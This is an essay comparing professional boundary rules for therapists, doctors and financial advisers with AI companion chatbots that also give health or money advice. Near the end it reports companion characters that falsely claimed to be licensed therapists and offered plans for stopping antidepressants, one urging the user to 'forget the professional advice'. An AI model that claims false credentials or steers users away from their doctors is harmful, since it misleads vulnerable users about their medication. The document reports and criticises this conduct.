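# Professional boundary rules and AI companions that give health or money advice

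## Companions that advise, and the question they raise

Therapists, doctors and some financial advisers work under rules that restrict friendship, romance and business dealings with the people they advise. The rules reflect a worry that a second relationship can bias the adviser's judgement and make it harder for the client to doubt the advice or leave. The rules were written with human advisers in mind, but some AI systems now act as both friend and adviser.

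A companion assistant is an AI system that keeps up a friendly or romantic relationship with a user and also gives advice, for example about a prescription or credit card debt. Its provider is the company that builds or runs it and earns money from it.

The relationship half of that definition matches what lawmakers and the trade press call a companion chatbot. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a product built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship, whereas a general assistant answers a question and the session closes. Companion chatbots run on a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT. Developers add a written persona, a store of memories from earlier conversations, and cues that make the output feel human. Documents filed in a Texas federal court in December 2024 list typing indicators, an occasional "um", and pauses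 that imitate a person composing a reply among the cues at Character.AI, a service whose users create characters and talk to them. California's 2025 statute on companion chatbots defines them by capability, covering systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. This definition is useful because one person may treat a general assistant as a companion while another uses it only as a tool.

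People confided in conversational programs long before those programs could give useful advice. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences back into questions, and users still opened up to it. The companion app Replika followed in 2017 and Character.AI's public version in 2022. According to Rijo, Character.AI had more than twenty million monthly users by May 2026.

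### How a friend becomes an adviser, and the reverse

Someone who downloads a companion app for company will sooner or later mention the tablets they take to sleep or the rent they owe. Research on disclosure helps to explain why. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, reviews an experiment in which people told a computer interviewer more about their symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress than others told a human one. They knew it was a machine and had less fear of being judged. Grohol also describes a study that followed users of a social chatbot over time and found that their trust and self-disclosure rose together. By the time a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, the companion may already have much of the information a doctor would ask for.

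Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. About a third of those users had chosen to discuss important or serious matters with a companion instead of a person. The published summary does not show how many of those matters concerned health or money.

Some people also start using a general assistant because it is good at CVs and lab results, then come to treat it as a friend. One American in a 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University called AI a friend because it "understands me, advises me and helps me write e-mails".

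Far more people seem to take this second path, at least among adults. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the centre's report on the survey, found that 83% of the people it classes as AI companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, 64% had used Google's Gemini, and 8% had used Character.AI. The survey's wording is unlikely to explain the gap, since its first question named Character.AI alongside ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A rule that covered only apps sold as companions would miss most of the people in this sample.

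Grohol sorts relationships with AI into three kinds (substitute therapist, friend and romantic partner) but adds that real use is messier and moves between them. A professional code can rely on clients knowing when an appointment starts, but a chat with an AI has no equivalent moment.

### How common the combination is

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. These figures alone don't show how many of the companion users had also asked for advice, which could be almost none or all of them.

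The Elon survey is more direct evidence because the people who answered its questions about health and money had already been identified as companion users. YouGov ran the survey in May 2026. Of American adults who use the internet, 27% qualified as companion users, and 1,000 of them completed the full questionnaire. Among these, 67% had used AI to explore health, fitness or lifestyle choices, and 41% had used it for major financial questions such as investments and big purchases.

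The label "companion user" is generous, though. Anyone qualified who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, and the seven include amusing oneself and asking for advice on personal matters. A person who once asked for a limerick counts. How many see a friend in the machine depends on the wording of the question. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey and published its full tables, asked in several ways:

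| Question put to companion users | Share | As a share of all adult internet users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI has "become somewhat like a friend or confidante" | 17% | about 5% |
| Considers AI to be a friend | 31% | about 8% |
| Agrees that interactions with AI are "a kind of friendship" | 42% | about 11% |

The right-hand column shows each share multiplied by 27%, assuming that nobody outside the companion group thinks of AI as a friend. A fair estimate is between one in twenty and one in nine.

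Heavy AI users were more likely than light users to say AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidante (29% against 11%). They were also more likely to have asked it about health or lifestyle (80% against 44%) and about finances (57% against 11%). The published tables do not show how many people both saw AI this way and asked it for advice, but the friendship and health figures for heavy users add up to 109%, so at least 9% of them must be in both groups. The true share is probably well above that.

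Many Americans ask chatbots about health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report on a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) gives a lower figure, one adult in four, but it comes from a survey conducted from October to December 2025 that asked a different question.

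*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) cites a Pew finding that 49% of American adults had ever used a chatbot. Together with Pew's 34%, that means roughly seven in ten chatbot users ask health questions, about the same as the 67% among Elon's companion users. The surveys differ too much for a close comparison, but nothing in them suggests that people who lean on AI socially ask about their health more often than other chatbot users.

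Cost is part of the reason. Among Pew's respondents, 22% used chatbots because the information was free or cheap, and 18% because they were uncomfortable talking about the subject. HealthDay reports that among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not afford one. This matters for any proposal to keep the roles apart, because for some of these users the alternative to a friendly chatbot may be no adviser at all.

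There is less data on money advice. OpenAI says in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT financial questions. That is the company's own count, and it covers everything from household budgeting to investments. The 41% in the Elon survey is the better guide to companion users, subject to the reservations above.

### Health and finance features in 2026

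In 2026 providers began building features specifically for such questions. Kikuchi and colleagues mention the new chatbot tools for healthcare and cite March press coverage of one, Microsoft's Copilot Health. OpenAI had asked for medical information before it asked for bank details. When the finance feature appeared, Weatherbed (2026) responded with the line "After your health records, anything goes" in *OpenAI now wants ChatGPT to access your bank accounts*.

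OpenAI released that feature as a preview to American subscribers on its Pro plan on 15 May 2026, and extended it to the Plus plan on 25 June. Users link their accounts through Plaid, a service that connects apps to banks. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot move money. It can also store what OpenAI calls financial memories, such as a savings goal, a mortgage or a loan the user owes to their parents. OpenAI describes a further step, developed with the software company Intuit, that would let users apply for a recommended credit card without leaving the chat.

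Anthropic followed on 5 November with a test version of a personal finance feature for paying subscribers in the United States. Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) describes read-only access to up to two years of transactions. Users can ask where their money went that month or whether they can afford a spring trip. The feature carries no advertisements or sponsored recommendations, and Anthropic offers no cards or loans of its own through it. The company says it did not design the feature to give investment advice.

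Other providers offer similar features. On 9 April, Perplexity, an AI search company, widened the range of accounts its users can connect, as McGuirk (2026) announced in *Plaid and Perplexity expand integration to power personalized financial insights*. Gemini can analyse spending through the Google Wallet app, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*. Meta's Muse goes further and can pay by card online once the user approves the purchase.

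OpenAI and Anthropic present these features as tools to help people understand their finances, and neither launch announcement mentions companionship. But the features are part of general assistants that people already confide in. OpenAI's instructions begin with opening Finances from the ChatGPT sidebar, so a subscriber who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce can link a bank account from the same screen.

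### Terms from the human professions

Most of the vocabulary for this situation comes from professional ethics and law. A professional has a multiple relationship when they take on a second role with someone they advise, such as friend, lover or business partner. For example, a psychologist might open a café with a client. The older term is "dual relationship".

Ethicists call a departure from the usual professional distance a boundary crossing when it may be harmless or even helpful, as when a therapist goes to a client's graduation. They call it a boundary violation if it harms or exploits the client, for example if the therapist borrows the client's savings. The same act can be either, depending on the people and the circumstances, which is one reason professional codes leave a good deal to judgement.

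Discussing money advice requires two more terms. An adviser has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from giving a client worse advice. A broker who earns a higher commission on the more expensive of two funds has a conflict even when he recommends the cheaper one. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest. A trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance owes the child this duty, and must invest for the child's benefit even when another choice would pay the trustee more.

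These terms fit software imperfectly. A psychologist who befriends a client is both friend and professional, feels the competing demands of both roles, and can lose their licence for it. With a companion assistant, the user is attached to a character, while the provider, whom the user never meets, receives the income and makes the design decisions. The company can therefore have a conflict of interest even if it makes no sense to call the chatbot disloyal.

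### Competence, licences and double roles

Public criticism of AI advice often combines several complaints. Cohen (2026), in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*, quotes the president of a large American network of financial advisers, who would not give her bank details to "a totally unregulated AI tool that I know nothing about". Her objection covers regulation, privacy and unfamiliarity, and would apply equally to an assistant with no personality.

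One issue is whether the advice is competent. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals on a test of difficult personal finance tasks, and the model it used at the feature's launch scored 79 out of 100. Grohol is more worried about medicine, where a general chatbot can invent clinical guidance and present it as confidently as sound guidance. This is a greater concern when users can't check the answer, such as a suggested dose, than when they can, such as a spending total that Claude can trace to particular transactions. In both cases the issue is accuracy, which better models can improve.

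Whether the adviser may claim a licence is a separate question. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character.AI's parent company over a character that posed as a licensed psychiatrist. A provider can address that complaint by stopping characters from claiming a licence or by adding a disclaimer. OpenAI's disclaimer, for example, states that ChatGPT does not replace professional financial advice.

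Neither remedy addresses whether the same party should be both friend and adviser. A competent, licensed psychiatrist who begins an affair with a patient has still done something the profession forbids. Yet plenty of people have a sister who is a nurse, ring her before they ring the surgery, and are better off for it. The double role is therefore not inherently wrong, and it is not obvious which case a companion assistant resembles. In the Elon survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, and another 40% said they would miss it a bit. Some of these users also ask AI for advice about their savings.

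The objection to an AI being both companion and adviser depends largely on how closeness is supposed to harm the user. If it does harm only by making the advice worse, researchers could partly answer the question by testing friendly and neutral assistants on the same problems and comparing the answers. But closeness might also make a user slower to seek a second opinion, or more willing to pay for something the provider sells. The objection would then stand even if the assistant always gave good advice.

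## What the professions forbid, allow and leave to judgement

Professional codes restrict second relationships with rules that vary in strength. A flat ban has no exceptions. A presumption rules out a second relationship unless the professional can justify it. A case-by-case test leaves the decision to the professional, though an ethics committee or licensing board may review it afterwards.

The most detailed rules come from the therapy professions. American psychologists work under the *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) of the American Psychological Association (APA), and counsellors under the *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) of the American Counseling Association (ACA). The National Association of Social Workers (NASW) covers multiple relationships in Standard 1.06 of its code. Ken Pope's *Dual Relationships, Multiple Relationships, & Boundary Decisions*, an online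 collection for therapists, reprints that standard and extracts from about twenty other codes.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has an opinion on doctors treating themselves or their families, and the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, publishes guidance for them. American brokers answer to FINRA, their industry's self-regulatory body, and must follow Regulation Best Interest, a federal rule on the recommendations they make. The CFP Board, which certifies financial planners, has a code for them.

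| Profession | Rules | Main kind of rule | Friendship with a client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychologists | APA Standards 3.05 and 10.05–10.08 | Flat ban on sex with current clients; case-by-case test for most other second roles | Acceptable unless it could reasonably be expected to impair the psychologist's work or risk harm |
| Counsellors | ACA sections A.5 and A.6 | Flat bans on romance and on personal online relationships; case-by-case test for smaller departures | No counselling of friends if the counsellor cannot stay objective |
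| Social workers | NASW Standard 1.06 | Case-by-case test | Ruled out where it carries a risk of exploitation or potential harm |
| Doctors | AMA opinion on treating self or family; GMC guidance | Presumption against treating people close to the doctor | A reason to send a close friend to another doctor |
| US brokers and financial planners | FINRA Rules 3240 and 3241; Regulation Best Interest; CFP Board code | Limits on particular transactions; duties attached to the advice | No restriction on friendship itself |

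Professional associations and licensing boards enforce the therapy codes. The American Psychological Association can expel a psychologist who breaks its code, and state psychology boards can impose their own penalties. A breach does not by itself make the psychologist liable in court.

### Flat bans

The firmest rules concern sex. Psychologists may not have sex with a current therapy client, or with anyone they know to be the client's close relative, guardian or partner, and they may not end the therapy to get round the rule. They also may not take on a former sexual partner as a client. These rules apply regardless of the client's consent or the quality of the treatment.

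Counsellors face a wider ban. The American Counseling Association prohibits romantic as well as sexual relationships with clients, whether in person or electronic. A counsellor who exchanged love letters with a client by text message would be in breach even if they never touched. Another rule forbids any "personal virtual relationship" with a current client, even a non-romantic one, for example through social media. The association wrote that rule for human counsellors, but such a relationship is close to what companion apps sell.

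Some outright bans are about money. Counsellors may not accept a commission or rebate for referring a client to another professional. The American Psychoanalytic Association goes further, in the wording Pope reprints, and treats as unethical any financial dealing with a patient other than payment for therapy.

A flat ban takes the decision away from the professional, whose judgement may already be impaired by the second relationship. It is also fairly easy to enforce, because a board only has to establish that the affair or the payment happened. But it also prohibits some harmless relationships. Some therapists and clients would presumably have made happy couples, and the codes give them no way to show it while therapy continues.

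### Presumptions

The American Psychological Association's ban on sex with clients continues for at least two years after therapy ends. After that, the association accepts a sexual relationship with a former client only in "the most unusual circumstances", and the psychologist must demonstrate that there has been no exploitation. Relevant factors include how long and how intense the therapy was, how it ended, the client's present mental state, and whether the psychologist hinted during treatment at a later romance.

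The American Counseling Association bars counsellors from sexual or romantic relationships with former clients, and with those clients' partners and family, for five years. After that, the counsellor must consider in writing whether the relationship could be exploitative or harmful and, if so, must not enter it. Psychologists have a shorter waiting period but more to prove when it ends.

The American Association of Christian Counselors tells its members to presume that most dual relationships are troublesome. A counsellor who enters one has to show that the client gave informed consent and came to no harm. The association does not treat every dual relationship as harmful, because its members often counsel people from their own churches and a total ban would damage those communities. Counsellors may sometimes take on arm's-length acquaintances as clients, but not close friends or relatives.

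Doctors work under a similar presumption against treating people close to them. The AMA advises doctors generally not to treat themselves or their families, except in emergencies or for minor problems. The GMC also says doctors should avoid treating people close to them wherever possible. These rules address a friend or relative who becomes a patient, whereas most of the therapy rules address a client who becomes a friend, and both situations occur with companion assistants.

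### Case-by-case tests

Most second relationships between psychologists and clients fall under Standard 3.05, which defines three kinds of multiple relationship. In the first, a psychologist who has a professional role with someone also has another role with that person, as when he treats his own accountant. In the second, he has a relationship with somebody close to the client, as when he treats a woman and plays in a band with her husband. In the third, he promises a future relationship, for instance by offering a client a job once therapy is over.

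A second relationship with a client is not a breach in itself. The psychologist must stay out of it if it could reasonably be expected to impair his objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or if it otherwise risks exploiting or harming the client. A psychologist who treats a client's panic attacks expertly but also talks her into investing in his brother's restaurant has put her at risk of exploitation, even if the treatment is as good as ever. Good advice is therefore not a complete defence under this standard.

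The APA's code defines "reasonable" as the prevailing judgement of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances, given what the psychologist knew or should have known at the time. Whether a friendship breaches the code therefore depends on what the psychologist could reasonably have foreseen, not on how it turned out. If unforeseen trouble arises, the psychologist must take reasonable steps to resolve it in the client's interest.

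Under the APA ethics code, multiple relationships that would not reasonably be expected to impair the work or endanger the client "are not unethical". According to *Proposed Standard for Multiple Relationships in the APA Ethical Principles of Psychologists* (Lestina and Walljasper, 2007), the 1992 version already required psychologists to stay out of harmful relationships and acknowledged that they could not always avoid social contact with clients. The 2002 revision added a definition of a multiple relationship and the statement that some are acceptable.

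Psychology's rules do not treat any second relationship as misconduct in itself, partly because psychologists in small towns could not practise without breaking such a rule. Lestina and Walljasper, who worked in a small town themselves, describe a psychologist whose garage door breaks when the only repair business in town belongs to a former client's spouse. Another psychologist goes out for dinner, finds that the waiter is a client, and wonders how much to tip. Lestina and Walljasper also cite interviews with 16 psychologists in rural areas and small communities, all of whom had significant concerns about boundaries.

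*Boundary Crossings and the Ethics of Multiple Role Relationships*, a continuing-education course for therapists, also describes how rigid restrictions were relaxed over three decades. It says this happened because therapists cannot avoid every boundary crossing and because blending roles sometimes helps the client.

The tests differ in how much risk they allow and in whether a benefit can outweigh it. The NASW wording rules out dual relationships that carry a risk of exploitation or "potential harm". This is stricter than the psychologists' test if read literally, because almost any friendship could harm someone. A social worker who cannot avoid the second relationship must take steps to protect the client and set clear boundaries.

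The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy tells its members to avoid a dual relationship where the risks of harm outweigh the benefits to the client. The Canadian Psychological Association recognises that such a relationship may be inevitable or culturally expected in rural, indigenous or immigrant communities, and that it can make the work more useful. Its members have to ask what alternatives are feasible. A psychologist in a city can refer a neighbour to a nearby colleague, but one in a remote settlement may have no one to refer him to.

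Counsellors have the most explicit procedure, set out in Section A.6 of the ACA's code. It covers acts such as going to a client's wedding, buying something the client makes, or visiting the client's sick mother in hospital. The counsellor considers the risks and benefits, then takes precautions such as obtaining the client's informed consent, consulting a colleague and keeping a record. Where feasible, she writes down the reason, the hoped-for benefit and the likely consequences before the event. If she unintentionally causes harm, she must be able to show that she tried to put it right. A counsellor who changes role, for example to mediator, must also explain that the client can refuse the change.

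Lestina and Walljasper point out a weakness that all these tests share. The psychologist decides whether the relationship would impair his objectivity, and if it already has, he will find that hard to notice. They add that licensing boards in different states interpret the standard differently, and they want the code to set a minimum procedure for assessing a relationship and informing the client.

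### Loans, bequests and commissions

The rules for financial advisers look quite different. FINRA's Rule 3240 restricts brokers from borrowing from customers or lending to them. Rule 3241 limits when a broker can be a beneficiary of a customer's estate or hold a position of trust, such as executor. Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary customers when they recommend an investment, and it deals with the conflicts that commissions and other pay create. The CFP Board holds its certified planners to a fiduciary duty when they give financial advice.

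These rules do not target friendship itself. A broker may play golf with a client regularly for years. A counsellor invited to a client's wedding has to consider the invitation, take precautions and write a note for the file, while the client's broker can attend without taking any of these steps. The rules start to restrict the broker when the client's grateful father wants to leave the broker his house.

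The difference probably has to do with what each adviser sells. In therapy the relationship is a large part of the treatment, so a change in the relationship changes the service. A broker sells recommendations and transactions, and a loan, a bequest or a commission leaves records that a regulator can inspect. But rules about transactions don't cover every harm that closeness might cause. A client who is too fond of her broker to ask anyone else about his fees may lose a lot of money over the years, even if there is never a loan or bequest between them.

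Therapy codes are the strictest overall because they restrict both personal closeness and money dealings with clients. Counsellors, for example, may barter with clients only if the client asks, the arrangement is not exploitative, and bartering is accepted practice among local professionals. Some finance duties are also demanding, such as a planner's fiduciary duty, which applies even if the client is a friend.

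### Codes under revision

Several of these texts are about to change. The American Psychological Association's draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (December 2024) moves multiple relationships to Standard 2.03 and narrows the definition so that a second relationship would count only if it were "potentially conflicting". This would exclude the most innocuous overlaps. The draft keeps the sentence saying that harmless multiple relationships are not unethical. It also expands the standard on conflicts of interest so that psychologists would disclose sponsorships, gifts and similar support when appropriate.

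The draft also lists AI among the areas of psychologists' work that the code covers. The code would therefore bind a psychologist who helped design a companion assistant, but not the company that employed her.

Public comment on the draft closed on 19 March 2025, according to *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant to Psychology*, a bulletin for applied psychologists. The task force received more than 2,650 comments and planned to release a new draft for another round. The American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for its August 2026 convention, still listed a session on the revision and its "current draft". The existing code, which dates from 2002 and was last amended in 2016, stays in force until the association adopts a successor.

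American counsellors are closer to finishing their new code. *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), from NBCC, the body that certifies them, describes a shorter code with separate guidelines on fast-moving subjects such as AI. The governing board planned to adopt it at its autumn 2026 meeting, and the final text was due the same season, according to a notice on the American Counseling Association's web page for the *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026). American family therapists already have a new code, which their association, AAMFT (2026), brought into effect on 1 January.

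### Why the professions have these rules

The most commonly cited reason for boundary rules is that personal attachment can make even a well-meaning adviser less objective. A counsellor who is fond of a client may put off a painful question about his drinking, or accept an excuse she would have challenged in a stranger. Similarly, a doctor examining his teenage daughter may not ask about sex or drugs, and she may not answer truthfully if he does.

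An adviser can also understand a client's situation clearly and still put his own needs first. The Canadian code warns that conflicts of interest can lead psychologists to favour their own personal, social or financial interests over the client's. Psychologists must end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, but a lonely psychologist who looks forward to a client's visits has a motive not to notice that she is better. A second relationship gives a therapist more to gain from exploiting a client, but a therapist can do so without one, which is why the American Psychological Association forbids exploitation in a separate standard.

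Unequal power makes it harder for clients to protect themselves. Lestina and Walljasper describe how a client looks to the therapist for advice, approval and sometimes a sense of worth, and discloses painful things without the therapist doing the same. The therapist learns what the client is ashamed of and afraid to lose. They quote other researchers who hold that this power continues after therapy ends. If that's right, a client's agreement to a friendship or a loan is weaker evidence that she wants it than an equal's agreement would be. The imbalance also explains why consent is no defence to the ban on sex, and why the ban continues after treatment ends.

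The psychologist Karen Kitchener gave a further reason in 1988, based on role theory, the idea that each social role carries expectations about how its holder will behave. *Avoiding Exploitive Dual Relationships* (Gottlieb, 1993) builds on her argument that a second relationship becomes more dangerous as the expectations attached to the two roles diverge. Friends expect to take turns talking about their troubles and to forgive a late payment, whereas a therapist listens to the client and sends a bill. A client who has come to think of her therapist as a friend may feel betrayed by a bill she would once have paid without a thought, even though the therapist has met the standards of his profession.

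Kitchener's argument holds even when everyone means well and has good judgement. It also allows for degrees, since singing in the same choir as one's therapist creates few expectations that clash with therapy, whereas employing him creates many.

A less obvious risk to confidentiality arises when a psychologist treats people who know each other. In one of Lestina and Walljasper's examples, a client tells his psychologist that he is suing his former girlfriend for custody of their child. She is a previous client of the same psychologist, and either parent could now demand the records. In another, a mother complains in a session about her daughter's new boyfriend, whom the psychologist is also treating. Even if the psychologist reveals nothing to either of them, he can't forget what he knows or explain to the mother why he has become so careful about what he says.

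The last reason is the risk of escalation. The psychiatrists Thomas Gutheil and Glen Gabbard, whose 1993 article shaped the modern distinction between boundary crossings and boundary violations, warned that small departures can gradually lead to serious misconduct. For example, a session runs over, then moves to a café, then turns into dinner, with no step looking much worse than the one before. Lestina and Walljasper quote an observation that most multiple relationships that became unethical "began insidiously".

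This is an argument for caution about acts that are harmless in themselves, so it can justify very broad rules. But it is based on cases that ended badly, and therapists who only let sessions run over do not come before ethics committees. In an article summarised in Pope's collection, Pope and his colleague Patricia Keith-Spiegel say that nonsexual crossings can harm clients but can also enrich therapy and strengthen the working relationship. A therapist who refuses a dying client's request for a hospital visit, for fear of where it might lead, has also made a mistake.

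### Gottlieb's model applied to one case

Because the codes leave so much to judgement, psychologists have written guides to making those judgements. *Dual Relationships & Other Boundary Dilemmas*, a survey of these guides, counts Michael Gottlieb's 1993 model among the most frequently cited. Gottlieb's model compares relationships on three dimensions: the adviser's power over the client, how long the relationship lasts, and how clearly it has ended.

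In a hypothetical case, a psychologist saw a woman every week for two years after her husband died. She stopped coming eight months ago, feeling much better, and he told her she could ring whenever she needed to. Now she is opening a café and wants him as a business partner.

He first considers his power over her. She came to him in grief, told him things she had told nobody else, and for a time discussed most of her decisions with him. His influence was considerable and may not have faded. If he had only given her an aptitude test for a career change, his influence would have been slight.

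Duration also matters. Two years of weekly sessions add up to about a hundred hours, long enough for her to grow used to relying on him. A single consultation would have created much less of a habit.

Then he asks whether the relationship has really ended. He thinks of her as a former client, but he told her to ring whenever she needed to, and she may well still think of him as her psychologist. The ending would be clear if both understood that the work was finished and neither expected to resume it.

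The same assessment applies to the café. As a partner he would have a say over her income for as long as the business lasted, with no agreed date for leaving. Both relationships therefore rate poorly, because each involves substantial power, lasts a long time and has an uncertain end.

Kitchener's point about expectations is another reason he should turn the offer down. As her psychologist, he ought to want whatever is best for her, including closing the café if it is making her ill, but as her business partner he has his own savings to protect and is entitled to argue for keeping it open. If the café failed and her depression returned, she would have lost her money and could hardly go back to him for treatment.

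Few colleagues would object to a milder version of the case. In this version, she saw him twice for career guidance five years ago, and both regarded the matter as closed. She is now selling a second-hand espresso machine, and he wants to buy it at the advertised price. His power over her was small, the contact was brief and clearly ended, and the sale will be over in an afternoon.

The cases in between are harder because the model has no scoring system for turning the three dimensions into an answer. The psychologist also does the rating himself, and if he badly wants to own a café, he may persuade himself that two years was not very long. He should therefore discuss the case with a colleague who has no stake in it before he answers her, and explain his reasons to her afterwards.

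## Three views: separate the roles, require loyalty, or welcome the expert friend

A psychologist who is unsure about going into business with a former client can consult a colleague before deciding. The provider of a companion assistant decides in advance, when designing the product, whether to combine companionship with advice for all its users. Views on this fall roughly into three groups. Some people would keep the two roles separate. Others would let one assistant do both if it put the user's interests ahead of the provider's. A third group thinks the combination is good for people, because few of them have a friend with a doctor's or an accountant's knowledge.

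Suppose a man has talked to a companion assistant most evenings since his divorce. One night he asks it whether he can stop taking his antidepressants, and the next night whether to pay off his credit cards with a new loan. Under a strict separation of roles, the companion would decline both questions and refer him to a doctor and a debt adviser, or to a separate tool. Under a duty of loyalty, it could answer but would have to put his interests first and tell him if a lender was paying the companion's provider. Supporters of the expert friend would want it to answer as a friend with professional training might, using what it already knows about his sleep and his overdraft.

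### Separate the roles

The same behaviour can be right in one relationship and wrong in another. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot says it can't discuss their personal life and suggests they look for help elsewhere. This reply would look like a fault in an app that screens people for mental health problems, but it could be a sensible limit for a maths tutor or a financial adviser. The user might even feel embarrassed at having raised the subject with a tutor or adviser.

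Earp and colleagues explain such judgements with a model in which relationships can serve four functions. Care means helping someone because they need it, without expecting anything particular in return. Transaction means trading benefits and keeping count. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, such as a director and an actor. Mating covers sexual and romantic partnership. Each kind of relationship calls for some of these functions and rules out others. Close friends help each other without keeping count, whereas a restaurant owner may turn away a hungry person who can't pay. The model describes what people expect of one another, and Earp and colleagues add that it doesn't show those expectations to be right.

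A companion that also advises on loans combines a caring relationship with a commercial one. The man in the example tells it about his debts as he would tell a friend, but a friend doesn't charge for listening or earn a commission on what he borrows. Earp and colleagues expect this mix to confuse people about which norms the assistant will follow and which they should follow themselves. Kitchener described the same clash of expectations, except that the therapist in her example was one person and the client could see both of his roles.

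A company usually provides the companion assistant, and Earp and colleagues call the resulting arrangement a layered relationship. They compare it to hiring a nanny. The parents' relationship with the nanny is mainly a transaction, while her relationship with the child is mainly one of care, within the limits of her contract. Similarly, someone who befriends a companion assistant also does business with its provider. The provider decides whether the companion is professional or flirtatious, and can change it or switch it off.

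The comparison with the nanny fails in a way that matters for advice. Decent parents care about the child for her own sake, and if they had to let the nanny go, they would try to prepare the child for it. The nanny may also have grown fond of the child. A provider's position doesn't give it that kind of concern for the user. It gains when the user keeps talking, and it can drop the service if using its computers for something else would make more money. When Replika's provider changed the app in 2023 so that companions no longer returned sexual advances, some users said the update had harmed them.

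Consumer advocates worry more about what companions say when someone asks for medical help. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for two American consumer groups, describes long conversations with five popular Character.AI characters that presented themselves as therapists or psychiatrists. The tester posed as an adult unhappy with their antidepressants. Two characters at first told the user to speak to a doctor but later offered plans for coming off the drug. When the user mentioned that their psychiatrist thought the drug was helping, one of the two replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The report covers only one tester and five conversations, so it can't show how often this happens.

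Hengesbach and Winters want Character.AI to enforce its own ban on characters that give medical advice, and they want lawmakers to prohibit chatbots that falsely claim a licence, professional experience or confidentiality. They do not ask for companions and advisers to be separated, but a companion platform that enforced such a ban would separate them, at least for medicine. One of the two groups, the Consumer Federation of America (2025), had already joined a complaint to state attorneys general and licensing boards, arguing that therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio practise medicine without a licence. That argument is weaker against a companion that makes no professional claims and just answers the question about the tablets.

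Some European researchers, among them Mindy Nunez Duffourc and Stephen Gilbert, come closer to explicitly separating the roles. According to Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility*, they want chatbots to stop impersonating therapists and keep to basic, non-medical information. They also want chatbots to recognise when someone needs professional support and direct them to it. Max Ostermann, who works in Gilbert's group, says in a TU Dresden statement (2025) that the aim is to make general-purpose AI safe and helpful to use, so the researchers don't want to stop people talking to chatbots.

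A simpler remedy would be to keep the roles together and label them clearly. *Why we need safeguards for emotionally responsive AI* (Ben-Zion, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that labels are enough. Ben-Zion, a neuroscientist who studies stress, has seen people react to even slight emotional cues that they know are artificial. If that holds for companions, a disclaimer that the companion is not a doctor may do little to reduce the man's trust in his friend. Character.AI already shows a similar disclaimer below the chat, but the profile of one character that Hengesbach and Winters tested described it as "a licensed therapist".

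Earp and colleagues propose a looser separation, in which each assistant would have a clearly defined primary role and a few carefully limited secondary ones. An AI tutor could comfort a child upset about fractions, but it would not form a friendship that interfered with teaching. Regulators could ask providers to state publicly which role a system is meant to fill. Providers could then survey users from time to time, because a product sold as a tutor may become a confidant without anyone planning it.

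The same paper suggests that users might choose how much mixing of roles they are comfortable with. This concession weakens the separation considerably. The man who talks to his companion every evening would probably choose to keep everything in one place, partly because of his attachment to the companion. Therapy codes don't let a client's consent excuse an affair with the therapist, and for similar reasons, letting users choose their own settings may poorly protect those who are most attached.

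The biggest practical difficulty with separating the roles is that people seek help and companionship from the same chatbot. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts telling it private things in search of emotional support, though the tutor was not sold as a companion. According to Legis1's summary of an August 2026 Congressional Research Service report, the public does not always distinguish companion chatbots from general ones. A ban on advice from companion chatbots would therefore require a second rule to stop advice chatbots from acting as companions, and users would keep breaking that second rule.

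In Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health* (2025), Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society similarly complain that rules for AI therapy are written for clinics and don't cover the general chatbots many people in distress use at home. They would base duties on what happens in the conversation, whatever the product's label. For example, when a user talks of self-harm or shows signs of psychosis, the system should stop mirroring the user's delusions and refer the user to a person.

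Supporters of separation can borrow this idea. When the man asks about his tablets, the companion could announce a change of role, drop the endearments, answer as a plain reference tool, and change back later. Success would depend on whether he stops feeling that he is talking to his friend, and a change of tone may do little to weaken an attachment built up over months.

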